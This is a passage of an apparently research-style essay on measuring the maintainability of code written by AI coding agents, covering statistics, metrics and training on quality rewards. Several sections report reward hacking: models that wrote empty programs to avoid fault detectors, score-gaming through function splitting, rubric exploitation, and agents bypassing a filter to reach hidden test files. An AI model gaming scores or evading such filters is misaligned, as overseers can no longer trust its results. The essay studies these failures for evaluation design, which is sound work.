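In SWE-Maintain, most of the extra failures on agent code came from programs that were already failing their tests, so the evaluator has to remove bugs before measuring design. Passing a normal test suite may not be enough, since Patel and colleagues found that small differences in behaviour caused trouble even in code that had passed. A stricter check is to run thousands of random inputs through all the programs for a task and investigate every input that produces different results.

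Throwing out the programs with bugs would limit the comparison to tasks that every agent solved. If one agent's programs pass 90% of the time and another's pass 50%, that is at most half the tasks, and probably the easier half. Letting agents fix their bugs over a few rounds keeps more tasks in the comparison. The evaluator should still report how many programs never passed, because bad design may have caused some of those failures.

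The tasks need checking too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five experienced engineers review each task that an automatic filter had flagged. Having a few developers attempt each task would catch similar faults and provide human designs for comparison.

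### Where does the variation come from?

If one agent's programs take less work to change than another's, the reason could be better design, but it could also be a lucky attempt or the choice of tasks, changes or maintainers. Luck matters a lot for coding agents. *AgentLens* (2026) describes running the same agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

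An evaluator can separate these sources only by repeating each one, which is why some tasks need two programs from the same agent. A statistical model can then estimate how much variance each source contributes. If every agent does the same tasks, a task that is hard for everyone doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining error in an agent's average, relative to the other agents, is

error variance = *V*(task)/*T* + *V*(program)/(*TP*) + *V*(change)/(*TC*) + *V*(maintainer)/*M* + *V*(rest)/(*TPCM*).

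*T* is the number of tasks, *P* the number of programs per task, *C* the number of changes per program and *M* the number of maintainers. *V*(task) is how much the agent's standing relative to the other agents varies from task to task, and the other *V* terms are defined the same way. The table uses invented variances, with one program per task and five changes per program.

| Source of error | Variance | 20 tasks, 3 maintainers | 20 tasks, 12 maintainers | 80 tasks, 3 maintainers |
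|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Program | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Change | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Maintainer | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Rest | 36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The last two columns both require 1,200 changes per agent, but adding tasks reduces the error much more than adding maintainers. The error can't fall below 0.44 with 20 tasks, however many maintainers take part, or below 0.12 with three maintainers, however many tasks there are.

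*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) found this second kind of limit in existing benchmarks, most of which had tried only two or three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Even adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

When pooling results from different tasks, the evaluator should first subtract each task's average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that differences between tasks otherwise look like differences between agents.

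Expert ratings have the same problem with small numbers of tasks. Suppose the quality gap between two agents' programs varies across tasks with a variance of 1, and each expert's rating of that gap adds random error with the same variance. With 10 tasks, each rated by 100 experts, the average gap has an error variance of (1 + 1/100)/10 ≈ 0.10. With 40 tasks and one rating each, it is (1 + 1)/40 = 0.05. The 40 ratings give a more precise estimate than the 1,000 because the extra raters only reduce the error on the same ten tasks. It's still better to split the 40 tasks among several experts, since if one person rated them all, their taste for a particular agent's style would affect every rating.

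### How many tasks are enough?

To compare success rates, the evaluator can have the same maintainer make the same change to both agents' programs. If *p* is the share of these pairs in which only one change succeeds, and *d* is the difference between the agents' success rates, the number of independent pairs needed is

*n* = [1.96√*p* + 0.84√(*p* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SWE-Maintain found an average difference of 5.6 points. If 20% of pairs differ, detecting a difference that size takes about 500 pairs. About 100 of those pairs would differ. In 64 of the 100, only the better agent's program would get a working change, and in the other 36, only the other agent's program would.

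| Difference in success rates | Pairs that differ | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 5.6 points | 10% | 250 |
| 5.6 points | 20% | 500 |
| 5.6 points | 30% | 750 |
| 2.8 points | 20% | 2,000 |

Five changes to the same two programs aren't five independent pairs, because a badly organised program may make all of them harder. If results from the same task have correlation ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many pairs, where *m* is the number of pairs per task. With five changes per task and a correlation of 0.25, the requirement doubles from 500 to 1,000 pairs, or 200 tasks.

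Treating updates from the same project as independent can change a study's conclusions. Chapados and colleagues used 35 version updates from one of their benchmarks, drawn from only six projects. Seven of eight estimated effects were statistically significant when they treated the updates as independent, but only four were when they grouped the updates by project.

### Do the quick measures predict the cost?

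With two programs per task, an evaluator can count how often the program the experts preferred also took less effort to change. Guessing would be right half the time. The evaluator can do the same for each static metric, but the more important comparison is with the number of lines, since earlier studies found that few metrics predict effort better than length does. To avoid picking a metric that did well by luck, the evaluator should use half the tasks to choose the metric and the other half to test it.

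Comparing averages across models would be much less informative. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) scored thirteen models. The ones that solved more contest problems also broke fewer code-quality rules per line (correlation −0.96) and got higher scores from a language-model judge (0.90). If quality and success both rise with a model's general ability, almost any quality measure will seem to predict success.

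A measure that passes these tests has proved itself only on code that nobody wrote to score well on it.

### What happens when agents aim for the score?

Telling agents their code's complexity scores can change the code a lot without making it much simpler. After each edit, Chapados and colleagues sent agents a list of the functions they had just changed whose cyclomatic complexity was above 6. On SlopCodeBench, this nearly eliminated erosion, the share of complexity in functions that score above 10. For GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from 0.70 to almost zero.

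Most of that improvement came from splitting functions into smaller ones. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the reduction remained after the researchers merged functions with a single caller back into that caller. These three models did simplify some code, writing 14–21% fewer branches in total.

The simpler code didn't clearly help with later steps. When agents also got feedback on test coverage, the share of hidden tests they passed at the last step was 1.7 points lower on average (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). These agents had been extending their own code for several steps, so this is some evidence that lower erosion doesn't make code easier to extend. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in larger programs but haven't tested this.

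The experiment also shows the value of a good control group. Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion fell by 0.38 when it got only a general reminder about code quality, and giving it the measurements reduced erosion by only 0.05 more.

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, gave an agent access to Code Health scores while it refactored 24,620 programs from programming contests. The share of programs that still passed their tests and had a better Code Health score rose by 21 to 26 points. But the score that guided the agent was also part of the measure of success. The agent also introduced new coupling problems and used three to five times as many tokens. One of the researchers works for the company that sells Code Health.

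### Training on quality rewards

A measure's flaws matter more when a model is trained on its scores than when the model is only given instructions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score over many attempts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias, and the bias may be easier to exploit.

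In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for code without detectable faults learned to write empty programs or just comments. They fixed this by also rewarding the model for passing tests. The combined reward improved quality scores, but those scores came from the same detectors used in training, so they can't show whether the code was better in other ways. The maintainability detector was mostly a type checker and had little to do with architecture.

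Kadam did use measures left out of training. He trained two Gemma 4 models, rewarding them for code that passed tests without any warnings from code analysers. The table compares each trained model with the original, using the best of four attempts for both.

| Measure | Gemma 31B, original | Gemma 31B, trained | Gemma 26B, original | Gemma 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
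| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Language-model judge (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Programs both working and secure | 55% | 56% | 50% | 53% |

Rule violations, which are closely related to the training reward, fell by about a third. Among the other measures, only the judge's higher score for the 26B model was statistically significant. Human raters scored the trained models' code just 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26. So most of the gain didn't carry over to the other measures, although a small improvement is possible. The tasks were mainly short Python programs, which require few architectural decisions.

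A reward can also favour better designs more directly. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, had an agent make 16 attempts at each task. A grading agent then used five criteria, such as whether the approach was suitable and the changes minimal, to rank the attempts that passed the tests. Training gave higher-ranked attempts more credit without changing the total. If four attempts pass, for example, each normally gets a credit of 0.75. With quality weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, they get 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.38.

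After 28 training steps, the agent solved 62% of the tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 50% for an agent trained on test results alone. A different model, which wasn't told which agent had written what, rated the quality of the first agent's work at 4.03 out of 5 and the second's at 3.70.

That is encouraging, but the judge assessed only 30 tasks and used the same five criteria as the training. The comparison agent's performance had also just collapsed from 58.5% of tasks solved at step 20, which may have lowered the quality of its code. Because the criteria reward minimal changes, they could also discourage an agent from restructuring code that needs it.

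Research outside programming gives more reason for caution. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. When a weak judge scored the answers during training, the share of newly earned medical credits that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed at 15–21%. Even then, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise.

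A design rubric could fail in the same way if it gives credit for interfaces and separate modules but doesn't mention unnecessary ones.

Gains from rubric training sometimes carry over to other judges. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that the improved answers also got higher scores from two judges that came from other model families and didn't use the rubric.

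None of the studies that trained coding agents measured whether the agents' code became easier to change. Until someone does, an evaluator should measure the effort that later changes require, keep that measurement out of training, and use it to recheck the quick measures on each new generation of agents. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the model, and a growing gap between the two judges is a warning sign.

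Agents could game even a measure of how much work later changes take. An agent trained on it might learn which kinds of change the evaluator tends to request, or write code that only models from its own family find easy to work with. Requesting new kinds of change and having other companies' models make them would make both tricks less useful.

### Cost, leaks and stronger maintainers

Using three agent maintainers to compare two agents would take 200 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 6,000 changes. At an assumed $5 each, they would cost $30,000. Having people make one change to each program in 40 of the tasks might take 240 hours, or $24,000 at $100 an hour. For comparison, Kadam's evaluation cost about $64,000 in model fees.

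Writing the tasks, which the evaluation needs most, would cost far more. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 200 tasks would take more than 8,000 hours, which comes to over $800,000 at $100 an hour.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) supports evaluations in which agents act over many steps, but warns against making every test an expensive simulation. It makes most sense to run the full protocol occasionally, to learn which quick measures to trust the rest of the time.

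The tasks must also stay private, because models may train on anything published. In Kadam's experiment, the trained 31B model scored 7.7 points below a single attempt by the original model on an old public benchmark, but about the same as the original on contests held after its training data ended. Leaked answers could explain this, as could the original model's near-perfect score on the old benchmark, which left little room to improve. Agents may also look for hidden files. Chapados and colleagues found that agents on one benchmark routinely bypassed a filter meant to keep them out of such files, until the researchers isolated the files properly.

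The results will always depend on which changes the evaluator considers likely. Publishing the results by type of change lets readers weight each type by how likely they think it is. The evaluator could also have two people write separate lists of changes and check whether both lists produce the same ranking.

The agents used as maintainers also improve quickly. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If future agents can make almost any change to almost any program, success rates will no longer distinguish between designs. For example, if two designs produce different outcomes in only 5% of paired attempts, their success rates can't differ by more than 5 points, although one design may still take more work to change.

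An evaluator could keep one open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) as a fixed maintainer so that results from different years are comparable. The evaluator could also test new models alongside it. Giving the old programs to new maintainers would show whether the earlier rankings still hold.

### A cheaper version

A smaller study could use 50 tasks, three changes per task, two agent maintainers and no people. Comparing two agents would take 600 changes, or about $3,000 at the same assumed price. Writing the tasks would take a quarter as much work as in the larger study. Assuming the same correlation between changes, the smaller study would have the statistical strength of about 100 independent pairs, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. It also couldn't show whether the designs suit human maintainers or whether expert ratings predict anything.

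An even smaller experiment could test whether architecture affects how easily agents can change code. A skilled developer would write two versions of each of 20 programs, one organised to suit a coming change and one not, with both passing the same tests. Several agents would then make the change to each version. This can't show which agents design well, and the developer would probably make the versions differ more than agents' designs normally do. But if the agents found both versions about equally easy to change, there would be little reason to run the full protocol, except to find out how much work the designs create for people.
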